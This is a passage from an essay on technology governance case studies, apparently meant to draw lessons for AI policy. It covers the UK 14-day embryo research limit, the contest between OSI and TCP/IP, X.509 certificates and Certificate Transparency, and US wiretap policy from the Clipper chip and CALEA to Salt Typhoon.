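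The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) summarises a fuller version of the argument, which the philosopher Persson gave later. He argued that a small child who grows to be six feet tall is the same individual throughout, but that the earliest embryo is not the same individual as the later person, since it also turns into a placenta and an amniotic sac. But Persson did not think that belonging to the human species was enough to give an embryo special value, because he thought such value came from mental powers such as self-consciousness. *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?*, published by the British fertility and genetics charity PET, raises another objection, that twinning seems an odd basis for the limit because no embryo in a research laboratory will ever become an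 individual.

Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number of days. She said in 2008 that a developmental stage would be "disputable", because another scientist might propose a more important stage or say that a particular embryo was developing late. But "everyone can count up to 14", she said in a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

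Biology did not require a limit of exactly 14 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when early neural development begins, and a Home Office inspector suggested 20. Someone concerned with pain might care more about when the central nervous system starts to form, at about 22 or 23 days. Warnock saw no objection to experiments at any stage but, according to Croft, recognised that public feeling required a limit. Seven of the committee's 16 members dissented on embryo research, its most divisive subject.

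### The 1990 law and its spread

Before 1990 the only controls on embryo research in Britain were voluntary. Parliament then chose to allow the research under licence for certain purposes rather than ban it entirely. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* prohibited anyone from keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appeared. It also treated the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, "beginning with the day when the gametes are mixed" and not counting any time the embryo spent in storage. If a laboratory mixed eggs and sperm on 1 March and never stored the embryo, the period would end on 14 March. If the streak appeared on 13 March, the scientists would have to stop then. The 14-day limit is a proxy, like the numerical thresholds in some AI laws, but the Act also names the feature that the limit stands for.

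Jonathan Montgomery, a former chair of the Nuffield Council, an independent British ethics body, argues that the limit also kept the parliamentary debate focused on very early embryos. When some members of Parliament raised the prospect of experiments on beings that could feel, ministers could reply that the strict limit ruled out such experiments. The Warnock report had used the limit in the same way. It acknowledged public anxiety about growing a child entirely in a laboratory, said such developments were "well into the future", and pointed out that its proposal would make them criminal anyway.

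When the 14-day limit was new, laboratories could keep embryos for at most five or six days, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021). The Nuffield Council's 2017 background paper says that they could not keep embryos beyond seven to nine days until shortly before 2016. By either estimate, laboratories could not keep embryos for as long as the limit allowed.

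Canada, South Korea and Sweden also wrote the limit into law. Israel regulated embryo research without specifying a limit, while Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia and Turkey banned the research. In the United States, scientists could not use federal money for embryo research, but no federal law prevented privately funded scientists from going past 14 days. Matthews and colleagues found that, as of 2021, scientists everywhere appeared to observe the limit, whatever their country's law.

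### The 2016 experiments

In 2016 two teams grew human embryos almost to the limit, one led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at Cambridge and the other by Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York. The method came from work on mice. An embryo can't be observed once it implants in the womb, so the Cambridge group gave mouse embryos a substitute surface to attach to. In *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* (2017), Morris, who had worked in the group, describes a soft gel coated with proteins such as collagen, and a nutrient medium containing serum from human umbilical cords. About 80 per cent of the mouse embryos attached, and around half of those developed into structures resembling the next natural stage.

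The group later grew embryos on clear plastic to film them through a microscope. Once the embryos had attached, the group moved them to a second medium with added hormones. This medium also replaced the cord serum, whose quality varied between batches, with a standard substitute. When the Cambridge scientists began using the method on human embryos, they taught it to the Rockefeller team so that a second laboratory could reproduce the results.

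Both teams used human embryos left over from IVF treatment. Without maternal tissue, the embryos attached to the dish and separated into the cell types that form the fetus, placenta and yolk sac. Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development* describes development as normal for at least the first 12 days. *Mechanisms of human embryo development*, a later review, says the cultures reached day 13. The Cambridge team stopped because of the law, and the Rockefeller team stopped because of research guidelines.

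These experiments did not show that a laboratory could grow a healthy embryo well past two weeks. *Opening the black box* reports that only a small subset of the embryos continued to develop and that none formed a primitive streak. *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems* reports that another group later raised survival to 23.4 per cent by adding a three-dimensional gel and changing the medium. Even so, by 2016 the law had begun to stop experiments that scientists wanted to continue.

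### Proposals to move the limit

The first major change came from a professional body, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, including in countries with no relevant law. Its earlier guidelines prohibited growing human embryos beyond 14 days. In 2021 the society removed this work from its list of prohibited research without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion and said that specialist committees could consider individual proposals where they were legal and had broad public support. The change did not affect the limit in British law.

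The board of Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), considered the limit in November 2024, and the HFEA then recommended extending it to 28 days, as PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. The Health Council of the Netherlands had recommended the same number in 2023. A 28-day limit would let scientists study the third and fourth weeks of development, for which they have very little material. They can already learn about later development from miscarried pregnancies. The HFEA acknowledged the objection that laboratories should first learn more about the period before day 14, but concluded that the case for extension was stronger.

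In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days. This would let scientists study more of early organ formation and the closing of the neural tube, which develops into the brain and spinal cord. For any project that went past 14 days, scientists would have to justify a specific limit, which could be well below 30 days, and the HFEA would make that limit a condition of their licence. The legal limit in Britain is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change it.

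Reactions to the report differed over the evidence of benefit. Norah Fogarty of King's College London said that scientists had to study the stages at which miscarriage and congenital conditions arise. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, replied that members of the public had learned of the expected benefits from scientists who stood to gain from the change (both in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*). She also recalled exaggerated promises about cures from embryonic stem cells. The public may be less decided than either side suggests. *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* found that 38 per cent of the public accepted research beyond 14 days, 19 per cent opposed it and 43 per cent said they could not judge.

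### Embryo models and the legal definition

Embryo models create a problem that extending the 14-day limit would not solve. The amended British Act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which does not settle whether a sufficiently accurate imitation counts. Parliament also changed the start of the 14 days from the mixing of eggs and sperm to the day "the process of creating the embryo began". Scientists make a model from stem cells without fertilising an egg, and its development need not follow the natural timetable. Matthews and colleagues explain that a model could imitate an embryo of about 17 days in less than 14, without ever forming a primitive streak. Neither a count of days nor the appearance of the streak would then be a useful limit.

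Countries treat embryo models differently. Existing British regulations do not cover them, and *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* (McKay, 2026) reports that no US law defines when a model becomes an embryo. In Australia, a legal interpretation that treats models like embryos has effectively halted research on the models, according to a June 2026 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

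In 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, and PET published a voluntary code of practice for British scientists. Under the code, an oversight committee reviews proposed experiments, including how long scientists intend to grow an embryo model. The code does not set one time limit for all models, but it forbids transferring them into the womb of a person or an animal. In 2025 the ISSCR dropped its distinction between models of the whole embryo and models of a part, and asked for oversight, a scientific justification and a defined endpoint for all three-dimensional models. It also prohibited growing any model to the point where it might survive as a baby.

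The Nuffield Council supports the voluntary code as a first step but doubts it will be enough if, for example, scientists develop models that can feel pain. It wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct and to prohibit the use of models for reproduction. The choice of other limits depends on which features of a model matter morally, and Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed an ethical framework for that question (Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*).

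Some evidence suggests that the 14-day limit encouraged scientists to develop embryo models. *Bioengineering in vitro models of embryonic development*, a 2021 review, says that scientists developed them because embryos were in short supply and growing human ones was restricted. Brivanlou's laboratory later worked with blastoids, models of the embryo at the stage when it implants. In *The emergence of human gastrulation upon in vitro attachment*, De Santis, Rice and colleagues cite scarce tissue and ethical considerations to explain why human development at this stage remains obscure.

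But scientists had other reasons to want models, and they started work on them before the limit restricted their research. In 2014 Zernicka-Goetz and a colleague used mouse stem cells to reproduce a step in early development, although no 14-day rule applied to mice. Stem cells multiply in the laboratory, so scientists can make many similar models and run experiments that would need more embryos than patients donate. US rules on federal funding gave American scientists another reason to avoid embryos. The limit probably made models more attractive for studying the third week of development, but scientists would have built them anyway because embryos were scarce and models were useful. The Australian case is clearer evidence that a legal definition can affect which experimental system scientists use, because the definition there stopped work on one.

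### Public trust and the cost of changing the number

The limit barely constrained researchers during its first 26 years in British law. Franklin credits the wider settlement with allowing controversial work, including research on embryonic stem cells and mitochondrial donation, to continue in Britain with less political conflict than in Germany or the United States. That settlement also included a specialist regulator, public consultation and criminal penalties, so the outcome can't be attributed to the limit alone. The limit helped most clearly in 1990, when ministers used it to answer fears about where the research might lead.

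Matthews and colleagues point out that the original compromise was uneven. Opponents of embryo research gave up the complete ban they wanted, while researchers gave up experiments they could not yet do. Smajdor therefore doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint. The scientists' conduct in 2016 is some evidence that it was, because they stopped when they had scientific reasons to continue, and no statute required those in New York to stop.

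The limit has since been hard to change. Ten years after the experiments, British law still set it at 14 days, although Parliament had revised other parts of the Act, widening the permitted purposes of research in 2001 and the definition of an embryo in 2008. Laboratories would not have to scrap anything if the limit rose to 28 days, so the delay is unlike the lock-in of railway gauges.

The obstacle to raising the limit is political. Critics regard a proposal to raise it just as it starts to restrict research as a sign that scientists will accept only rules that don't constrain them. Parliament also deliberately kept the decision for itself instead of giving it to the regulator, which made the 1990 promise more credible and any later change slower. The harm from the delay depends on what scientists would have learned from older embryos, which nobody can measure while the experiments remain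 illegal.

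## Internet standards: an official design that lost, and a fragment of it that stayed

In the late 1980s, many governments endorsed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of network standards, and the United States required federal agencies to buy products that followed it. Most buyers chose a rival design, TCP/IP, and the internet still runs on it. One part of the OSI programme survived in X.509, a format for digital certificates, which browsers now use to check the identity of websites.

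The architecture here is the set of protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. The purchasing rule was an attempt to choose that architecture directly. The certificates, and the public logs that engineers later built around them, are closer to oversight in the ordinary sense, because they let people check who they are dealing with online.

### How committees designed OSI

Both designs rely on packet switching, which breaks a message into small blocks and sends them separately across a network. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, built the first such network, the ARPANET, in 1969. Engineers then disagreed about how to link networks. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies wanted virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a connection before any data moves, much as a telephone exchange does. The French engineer Louis Pouzin wanted datagrams, packets that travel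 independently with no connection set up first.

*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces the rivalry between OSI and TCP/IP to 1975, when the telephone industry's standards committee rejected an international research group's proposed datagram standard as too risky and untested. Vint Cerf, the group's former chairman, went to ARPA and developed TCP/IP with Bob Kahn and a small community of ARPA contractors. Many of his former colleagues turned to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which set up the OSI committee in 1977.

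OSI divided computer communication into seven layers. The lowest dealt with cables and signals, the fourth with moving data between computers, and the seventh with applications such as email. Separate committees could then write standards for separate layers. OSI was meant to let computers exchange data regardless of manufacturer, which appealed to companies such as General Motors, whose dozens of plants used largely incompatible machines.

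The process was open and slow. Anyone with an interest could take part, every standard had to pass through four stages, and delegates complained about the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". IBM had its own network design to protect, and its representatives steered the discussions skilfully. The committees never settled the dispute between virtual circuits and datagrams, so they included both, which made the standards larger and more complicated. They published the overall model in 1984 and many of the detailed protocols later.

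They were planning for large networks that did not yet exist. Lottor's *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* lists 213 connected computers in August 1981 and 1,961 in October 1985.

### Government support and the 1990 purchasing rule

By the mid-1980s OSI had the support of most large computer companies and of governments in Europe, North America and Asia. Even the US Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, accepted a 1985 recommendation to move to OSI. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* quotes a July 1987 memo in which a senior defence official expected OSI to become the department's "sole mandatory interoperable protocol suite" two years after the government formally approved a federal OSI standard. In 1988 seven countries, including Japan, Britain and West Germany, formed a group to coordinate their official versions of OSI. Lawrence Landweber, who helped found an early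 American academic network, recalls in the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) that almost every government outside the United States actively opposed the internet as a non-standard American technology.

The US version was the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP). OSI allowed many options, some of them incompatible, and GOSIP specified a set that would work together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in August 1988, and it became mandatory in federal purchasing on 15 August 1990. *GOSIP Overview*, a summary from the period, called the standard "compulsory and binding".

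The rule left agencies a lot of freedom. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, tried to correct the belief that agencies had to convert their networks at once. The rule covered new networks and major upgrades. The head of an agency could waive it if compliance would obstruct the agency's mission or cost too much, and NIST was not responsible for enforcing it. Cerf had an obvious interest in a lenient reading, but NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the second version of the rule, confirms the most important exception, which is that agencies could also buy other network products "for the indefinite future".

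### Why buyers chose TCP/IP

TCP/IP had working software years before most of OSI did. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to add it to popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. When the purchasing rule took effect in 1990, OSI's committees still had not finished the standards for directories, network management or finding routes through a changing network.

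TCP/IP was also free to implement, whereas companies had to buy each paper copy of the OSI standards from ISO. Nowicki (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, recalls being the only TCP/IP engineer at the computer maker Sun Microsystems in the 1980s, while a whole team worked on OSI. Sun included TCP/IP in its operating system at no extra charge, and its OSI product earned very little. The Corporation for Open Systems, which promoted and tested OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its internal network in 1987 because Sun did not yet support OSI.

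The number of users then became an advantage in itself, because people join a network to reach other people. Lottor counted about 28,000 computers on the internet in December 1987, 80,000 in January 1989 and 376,000 in January 1991. Chiappa (2013), an engineer who took part in these events, argues in *OSI*, a comment on Russell's article, that Russell dwells too much on committees and too little on this head start.

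Administrators who preferred TCP/IP could keep using it because the rule governed only what agencies bought. Milo Medin, who ran the network at a NASA research centre, told Nowicki that suppliers had to offer a working OSI product but that agencies didn't have to buy it. That was a generous reading, since the 1991 text said that agencies "shall" use GOSIP when buying equivalent products, but no official was responsible for correcting such readings.

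OSI found customers for a while. NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI* (1992) put world spending in 1991 at $1.2 billion on TCP/IP and $550 million on OSI. In March 1991 a trade report, *The Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), still predicted that OSI would replace TCP/IP.

The internet's protocols also had faults. In 1992 several internet leaders, worried about limits on addresses and routing, recommended that engineers consider some OSI protocols. Hundreds of engineers protested and replaced the leaders. *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* treats the phrase in its title, which the engineer David Clark coined that year, as a summary of the engineers' values. The internet's own remedy, a new addressing protocol called IPv6, dates from 1996 but carried only about 1 per cent of traffic in 2013. This slow adoption is a real drawback of path dependence,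 but it does not show that OSI would have served people better overall. OSI did not have a ready solution to the security problems that Bommasani and colleagues regret, either. The 1991 version of GOSIP still listed security among the subjects that needed further work.

### How the mandate ended

At the request of the White House budget office, NIST appointed a panel of nine federal officials to review the policy. Commenting on the panel's draft, the networking columnist Bradner (1994) wrote that the people who had to make networks work had been "voting with their designs for quite a while". In its final report, which appeared in May 1994, the panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all of the government's needs, and advised agencies to consider cost, existing equipment and the products on the market (NIST, *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*,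 1994).

NIST proposed new rules that September. In May 1995, its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement to specify OSI, which had lasted less than five years, and allowed agencies to use internet standards instead.

### X.509 and the directory that nobody built

OSI's planners also wanted a worldwide electronic directory of people, organisations and computers. The telephone standards committee published the design, X.500, in 1988. Each entry would have a unique name based on its place in a tree that ran from country to organisation to department to person. One document in the series, X.509, defined a certificate that users could present to prove their identity.

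A certificate links a name to a public key. The key's owner keeps a matching private key secret and uses it to sign data. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. The organisation that issues a certificate, called a certificate authority, signs it with its own private key.

Companies and governments set up their own directories, but nobody built the worldwide one. In 1994 Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, was designing a system for encrypting web traffic and needed a way to identify websites. It used X.509, which was already a published standard and was used by other security projects. Websites' domain names did not fit the directory's tree of countries and organisations, so engineers put them in a field meant for an ordinary name. A 1996 revision of X.509 allowed extra fields, and one of these now holds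 domain names.

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser uses the certificate as follows:

1. The site sends its certificate, usually with an intermediate certificate that connects it to a better-known authority.
2. The browser checks that the certificate covers the domain name the person asked for and has not expired.
3. The browser uses the public key in the intermediate certificate to check the signature on the site's certificate. It checks the intermediate certificate in the same way, and continues until it reaches an authority on a list supplied by the maker of the browser or operating system.
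4. The site signs data from the current connection with its private key. The browser checks this signature with the public key in the certificate, because an impostor could have copied the certificate but would not have the private key.
5. The browser may also check whether the authority has cancelled the certificate.

This system is weak because the browser accepts any authority on the list. X.509's designers expected a chain of certificates to follow the directory's tree, which would have shown who was responsible for each branch. Rules published in 1993 for encrypted email went further and let an authority certify only names below its own in the tree. The web adopted X.509 certificates but not the directory's tree, so a small company in one country could vouch for any site in the world, even if the site's owner had never dealt with it. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American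 digital rights group, counted about 650 organisations whose certificates major browsers would accept, although some of them operated under a parent authority's control.

The missing directory is only part of the explanation. The 1996 revision also let a certificate authority's own certificate limit the names the authority could vouch for. Authorities rarely accepted such limits, which would have reduced the number of customers they could serve.

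### The DigiNotar breach

In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, identified 531 fraudulent certificates. One of them, issued on 10 July, covered Gmail and other Google services. Anyone who held it and controlled part of the network between a user and Google could pose as Google and read the user's messages.

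Browsers that received the Google certificate checked with DigiNotar's server that it was still valid. Fox-IT found from the records of these checks that the certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The number of people affected may have been higher or lower, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and cancelled the fraudulent certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. The attack came to light in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Google had programmed Chrome to accept certificates for Google's own sites only from certain authorities, a protection that very few other sites had. Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. The Dutch government had to take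 over the company's operations and replace the certificates on government websites, and on 20 September a Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt.

### Certificate Transparency

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, and published it as an experimental internet standard in 2013. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the domain's owner has a good chance of finding out.

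Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed, timestamped receipt, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The authority puts the receipts in the finished certificate. A browser that receives the certificate checks that the receipts came from logs the browser's maker has approved.

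The logs use a structure called a Merkle tree to make tampering visible. Software calculates a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the entry changes. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. The operator signs and publishes that last hash. If the operator later altered or deleted an entry, a recalculated last hash would no longer match the published one.

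To prove that the log contains a particular certificate, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, which lets anyone recalculate the last hash. In a log of a billion entries, the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

Domain owners, or companies working for them, watch the logs for certificates they did not request. The false Google certificate went undetected for about seven weeks in 2011. If DigiNotar had been required to log it, Google could have seen it within about a day. Owners who do not watch the logs get much less protection, and the system cannot undo an interception that has already happened. Browsers generally trust a receipt without checking that the log operator later added the certificate.

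Certificate authorities had little reason to volunteer, since logging would expose their mistakes. Google made logging a requirement for certificates to be accepted in Chrome, starting in 2015 with a premium type. That September, Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for Google's own domain without permission. Symantec said its staff had created it during testing. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, and extended the requirement to every public authority for certificates issued after 30 April 2018. If one of these certificates had no receipts, Chrome showed visitors a warning instead of the site. Apple introduced a similar rule in October 2018, and Mozilla's Firefox followed in 2025.

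### Whether X.509 was good enough

One view is that X.509 was good enough and that replacing it would have been harder than repairing it. Every browser, server and certificate authority used the format. A replacement would have helped only once both sites and browsers supported it, and sites would have had to keep their old certificates for years to serve people with older software. The format was also adaptable. Engineers used its extra fields for domain names and log receipts, and because each certificate has a field identifying its signature method, they can change the method without inventing a new format.

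Replacing the web's certificate authorities proved difficult. DANE, an alternative published in 2012, lets a domain's owner publish its key in the domain name system, which is organized as a tree, unlike the certificate authorities. Under DANE, a Dutch company could vouch for an American site only if it ran part of the system above that site's name. But DANE depends on security signatures that most domains did not have, and the major browsers never adopted it for the web. It would also have given more power to the registries that run the top of the tree, some of which answer to governments that might want to intercept traffic.

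This argument is convincing for 2011, when hundreds of millions of people already relied on certificates. It is less relevant to 1994, when very few sites used encryption and a change would have been easy. Netscape's engineers had no better system available then, because the domain name system did not yet have security signatures. In Margolis and Liebowitz's terms, adopting X.509 looks like a reasonable choice that later became hard to reverse. Some of the resulting harm fell on people in Iran, who had no part in choosing either the format or the authorities.

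### Official backing and enforcement

The American purchasing rule, GOSIP, came too late to influence the design while it was still unsettled. By then, ARPA's contractors had been using TCP/IP for more than seven years, and the internet grew almost fivefold in the two years to January 1991. Arthur's model implies that only a large penalty on TCP/IP could have reversed such a lead, and GOSIP imposed none. An agency could comply by buying an OSI product and still run its network on TCP/IP.

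Stricter enforcement might not have saved OSI. Crocker, who managed a team that developed both OSI and TCP/IP software in the late 1980s, recalls in *GOSIP & compliance* (2022) that Europe was the centre of support for OSI but also a major source of TCP/IP revenue. If European buyers chose TCP/IP despite their governments' hostility to it, the loopholes in the American rule were probably not decisive. A strict rule would also have forced agencies to buy products that were incomplete or did not exist.

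ARPA's January 1983 deadline succeeded under easier conditions. The network was small, the replacement software worked, and the agency could disconnect anyone who ignored the deadline. Google could enforce its logging rule on a far larger network because Chrome had so many users that no certificate authority could realistically sell certificates Chrome would reject. Google is a private company, and website owners had no formal say in how it used that power.

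X.509 influenced the eventual design more than the purchasing rule did, although no government required websites to use it. It was available when Netscape needed a certificate format, and it brought a reliance on outside authorities that had made more sense inside a directory. The web would have needed some way to identify sites anyway, so OSI influenced only the form of the solution.

The purchasing rule was easy to abandon because few people depended on it. Withdrawing X.509 would disrupt almost every secure website, so engineers have corrected it by adding to it. Chrome began requiring their most important addition for new certificates 30 years after X.509 was published and almost seven years after the DigiNotar breach.

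## Government access to communications: the Clipper chip and the 1994 wiretap law

In the early 1990s the US government tried twice to keep wiretapping possible as telephone networks became digital. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device that government agencies could unlock. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone companies to build wiretapping functions into their networks. Clipper was defunct by 1996, but CALEA is still in force.

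The architecture in this case is the design of telephone switches, which connect calls, and of the encryption that keeps calls private. The Clipper chip and the 1994 wiretap law were both designed to let investigators with legal authority listen to a suspect's calls, so they were a way to oversee the people using the technology more than the companies making it.

### The Clipper chip and its divided keys

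The Clipper chip encrypted telephone conversations. The White House (1993) described inexpensive devices that people could attach to an ordinary telephone and that used a stronger encryption method than many then on sale. In February 1994 the White House announced that Clipper had become a voluntary federal standard, so agencies could buy it but nobody had to.

Each chip had its own key, an 80-digit binary number. The government divided every key into two parts and planned to store one with the standards agency NIST and the other with a division of the Treasury. According to an official description reposted by Godwin (1994), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, having one part alone would not make decryption any easier.

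Each part was 80 binary digits long, the same length as the key. To recover the key, officials would compare the two parts digit by digit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. For example, the four-digit parts 0110 and 1101 give the key 1011. Either part alone is consistent with every possible key, so someone who held one would still have about a trillion trillion combinations to try. If the key had been cut in half instead, someone who held 40 of its digits would have had only about a trillion left.

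During a call, the chip also transmitted its serial number and an encrypted copy of the temporary key for that conversation. Investigators with legal authority to tap the line would read the serial number, present their authorisation to both agencies and combine the two parts they received to form the chip's own key. They could then decrypt the temporary key and use it to decrypt the conversation. The chip's key never changed, so it could also be used to decrypt any earlier calls that someone had recorded.

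### Why Clipper failed

The main product to use the chip was a telephone attachment made by AT&T. The company had planned to sell it with an existing encryption method that gave the government no special access, but switched to Clipper at the government's urging. The government was the main customer, and few others bought one.

According to a description of the book *Privacy on the Line* on the website Skoob, opponents objected to the standard on civil liberties grounds and because it worked only in hardware, which ruled it out for companies that sold encryption as software. Opponents also objected that the encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not check it freely. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a product that American agencies could unlock.

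Another weakness of the voluntary standard was that criminals who knew about Clipper could buy a different product. The administration hoped government purchases would make the chip cheap and common enough that most people, including careless criminals, would use it anyway. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the access feature while still using the chip's encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) attributes the proposal's failure to both public opposition and security flaws.

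### What the wiretap law required

The FBI had told Congress that cellular phones, call forwarding and other new services were making court-approved wiretaps harder. CALEA, the 1994 law, required telephone companies to have equipment ready for wiretaps when an agency presented a court order or other lawful authorisation, but it gave agencies no new authority to wiretap.

The U.S. Code's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* lists four capabilities. A carrier must be able to:

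1. isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them without intercepting anyone else's;
2. isolate information about the customer's calls, such as the numbers dialled, where it is reasonably available;
3. deliver both to a government location away from the carrier's premises;
4. do this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other communications and the secrecy of the investigation.

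The law gave carriers four years to comply. It did not authorise law enforcement agencies to require or forbid any particular design. It also avoided the dispute over Clipper, because a carrier had to decrypt a customer's communications only if it had supplied the encryption and held the information needed to decrypt them.

### Who paid, and who wrote the standards

Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers modify equipment installed by 1 January 1995. This equipment counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay for the changes or the carrier substantially replaced it. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves.

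The FBI spent about $450 million of the fund on software licences, which it bought in bulk from manufacturers. The licences did not cover the cost of turning the software on. In the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), auditors reported what a small group of carriers told them about their switches:

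| Type of switch | Number | Compliant with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Landline, before 1995 | 4,135 | 1,624 (39%) |
| Landline, 1995 onwards | 1,285 | 1,285 (100%) |
| Mobile, 1995 onwards | 872 | 872 (100%) |

One landline company had not activated the software on any of its 1,900 old switches. Companies with unfinished work said they were waiting for the FBI to pay. Another carrier initially requested $170 million, when only about $45 million remained in the fund.

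These figures came from the carriers and may overstate compliance. They imply that 54 per cent of the landline switches complied, whereas the FBI put the national figure at 10 to 20 per cent. The auditors could not confirm the FBI's estimate either, because the law did not require carriers to report how many of their switches complied. But the gap in compliance between old and new equipment is large, which supports the view that building in a control is easier than adding it later.

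The law let industry write the technical standards, and a carrier that met them counted as compliant. If the FBI thought a standard inadequate, it had to ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to change it. The FBI had expected agreement within a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, manufacturers instead adopted a standard in December 1997 over law enforcement's objections.

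Privacy groups objected to the standard because it would reveal which mobile phone mast a caller was near. The FBI wanted it to include more functions, such as hearing the people left on hold during a conference call. The FCC approved six of these functions in 1999. A court sent four back for reconsideration in 2000, and the FCC approved them again in 2002. Meanwhile, the FCC postponed the original 1998 deadline several times.

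### Internet telephony

Congress had exempted "information services" from the 1994 law, which seemed to exempt the internet. In 2004 the FBI and other agencies asked the FCC to apply the law to newer services. The FCC agreed in August 2005, relying on a clause that covered any service replacing a substantial part of local telephone service.

The decision applied to companies that provided broadband over their own facilities, and to internet telephone services that could both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them. The telephony rule did not cover services that connected only their own users. Universities, libraries, technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed the extension in court. A federal appeals court upheld it in June 2006, and the companies had until May 2007 to comply.

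### Why the wiretap law lasted

Clipper depended on people choosing to buy it. Like the federal purchasing rule for OSI, it created some government demand but gave private buyers no reason to follow. Telephone companies, however, had to comply with CALEA. They were also easier to regulate than everyone who might write or use encryption software, because they owned fixed networks and needed licences to operate.

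The money reduced the carriers' resistance but did not end it. Newer switches complied fully, but the FBI's licences covered new equipment as well as old, so this does not show that carriers would have complied without payment. The stalled work on old switches is better evidence that payment mattered.

CALEA also survived changes in technology because it was closer to a performance standard, which specifies a result. Its four requirements could apply to both a 1990s telephone exchange and an internet telephone service, although engineers had to meet them differently in each. Clipper was a design standard tied to one chip, so when Blaze found the flaw, the government could not fix devices already in use with a small software change.

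All these differences occurred together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. CALEA also required a smaller change, because telephone companies had already helped police tap lines for decades. Clipper would have given the government a way into encryption that customers had bought to keep others out.

### The Greek phone-tapping affair

Anyone who gained control of the wiretapping functions CALEA required could use them. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used such functions to tap about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's, although the company had not asked for the functions.

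The manufacturer, Ericsson, had included wiretapping functions in the software for its switches. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that police and carriers would use to manage those functions and log their use. The intruders installed hidden software that switched the functions on and copied calls to other mobile phones. Ericsson found the hidden software while investigating why some text messages had failed, and alerted Vodafone in March 2005. Vodafone had it removed before investigators could trace who was listening.

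American law did not apply to Vodafone's Greek network. But manufacturers sell similar switches in many countries, so an access feature built for one government can end up in networks whose operators have no use for it and no procedures for guarding it.

### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into AT&T and Verizon and might have reached their wiretap systems (SecurityWeek, *China's Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon*). That November the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that carriers held because of court-ordered surveillance requests.

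Fortune (2024) reported that by late December a White House official had counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims. The number has since grown to hundreds of companies, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile largely escaped because its staff found the intruders early. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre and cut the cable to a compromised system.

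The breach exposed the wiretap systems, among other things, but investigators have not identified them as how the hackers got in. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) says the hackers used publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* blames companies for failing to divide their networks into separate sections, and the government for requiring them to keep old systems that are hard to defend.

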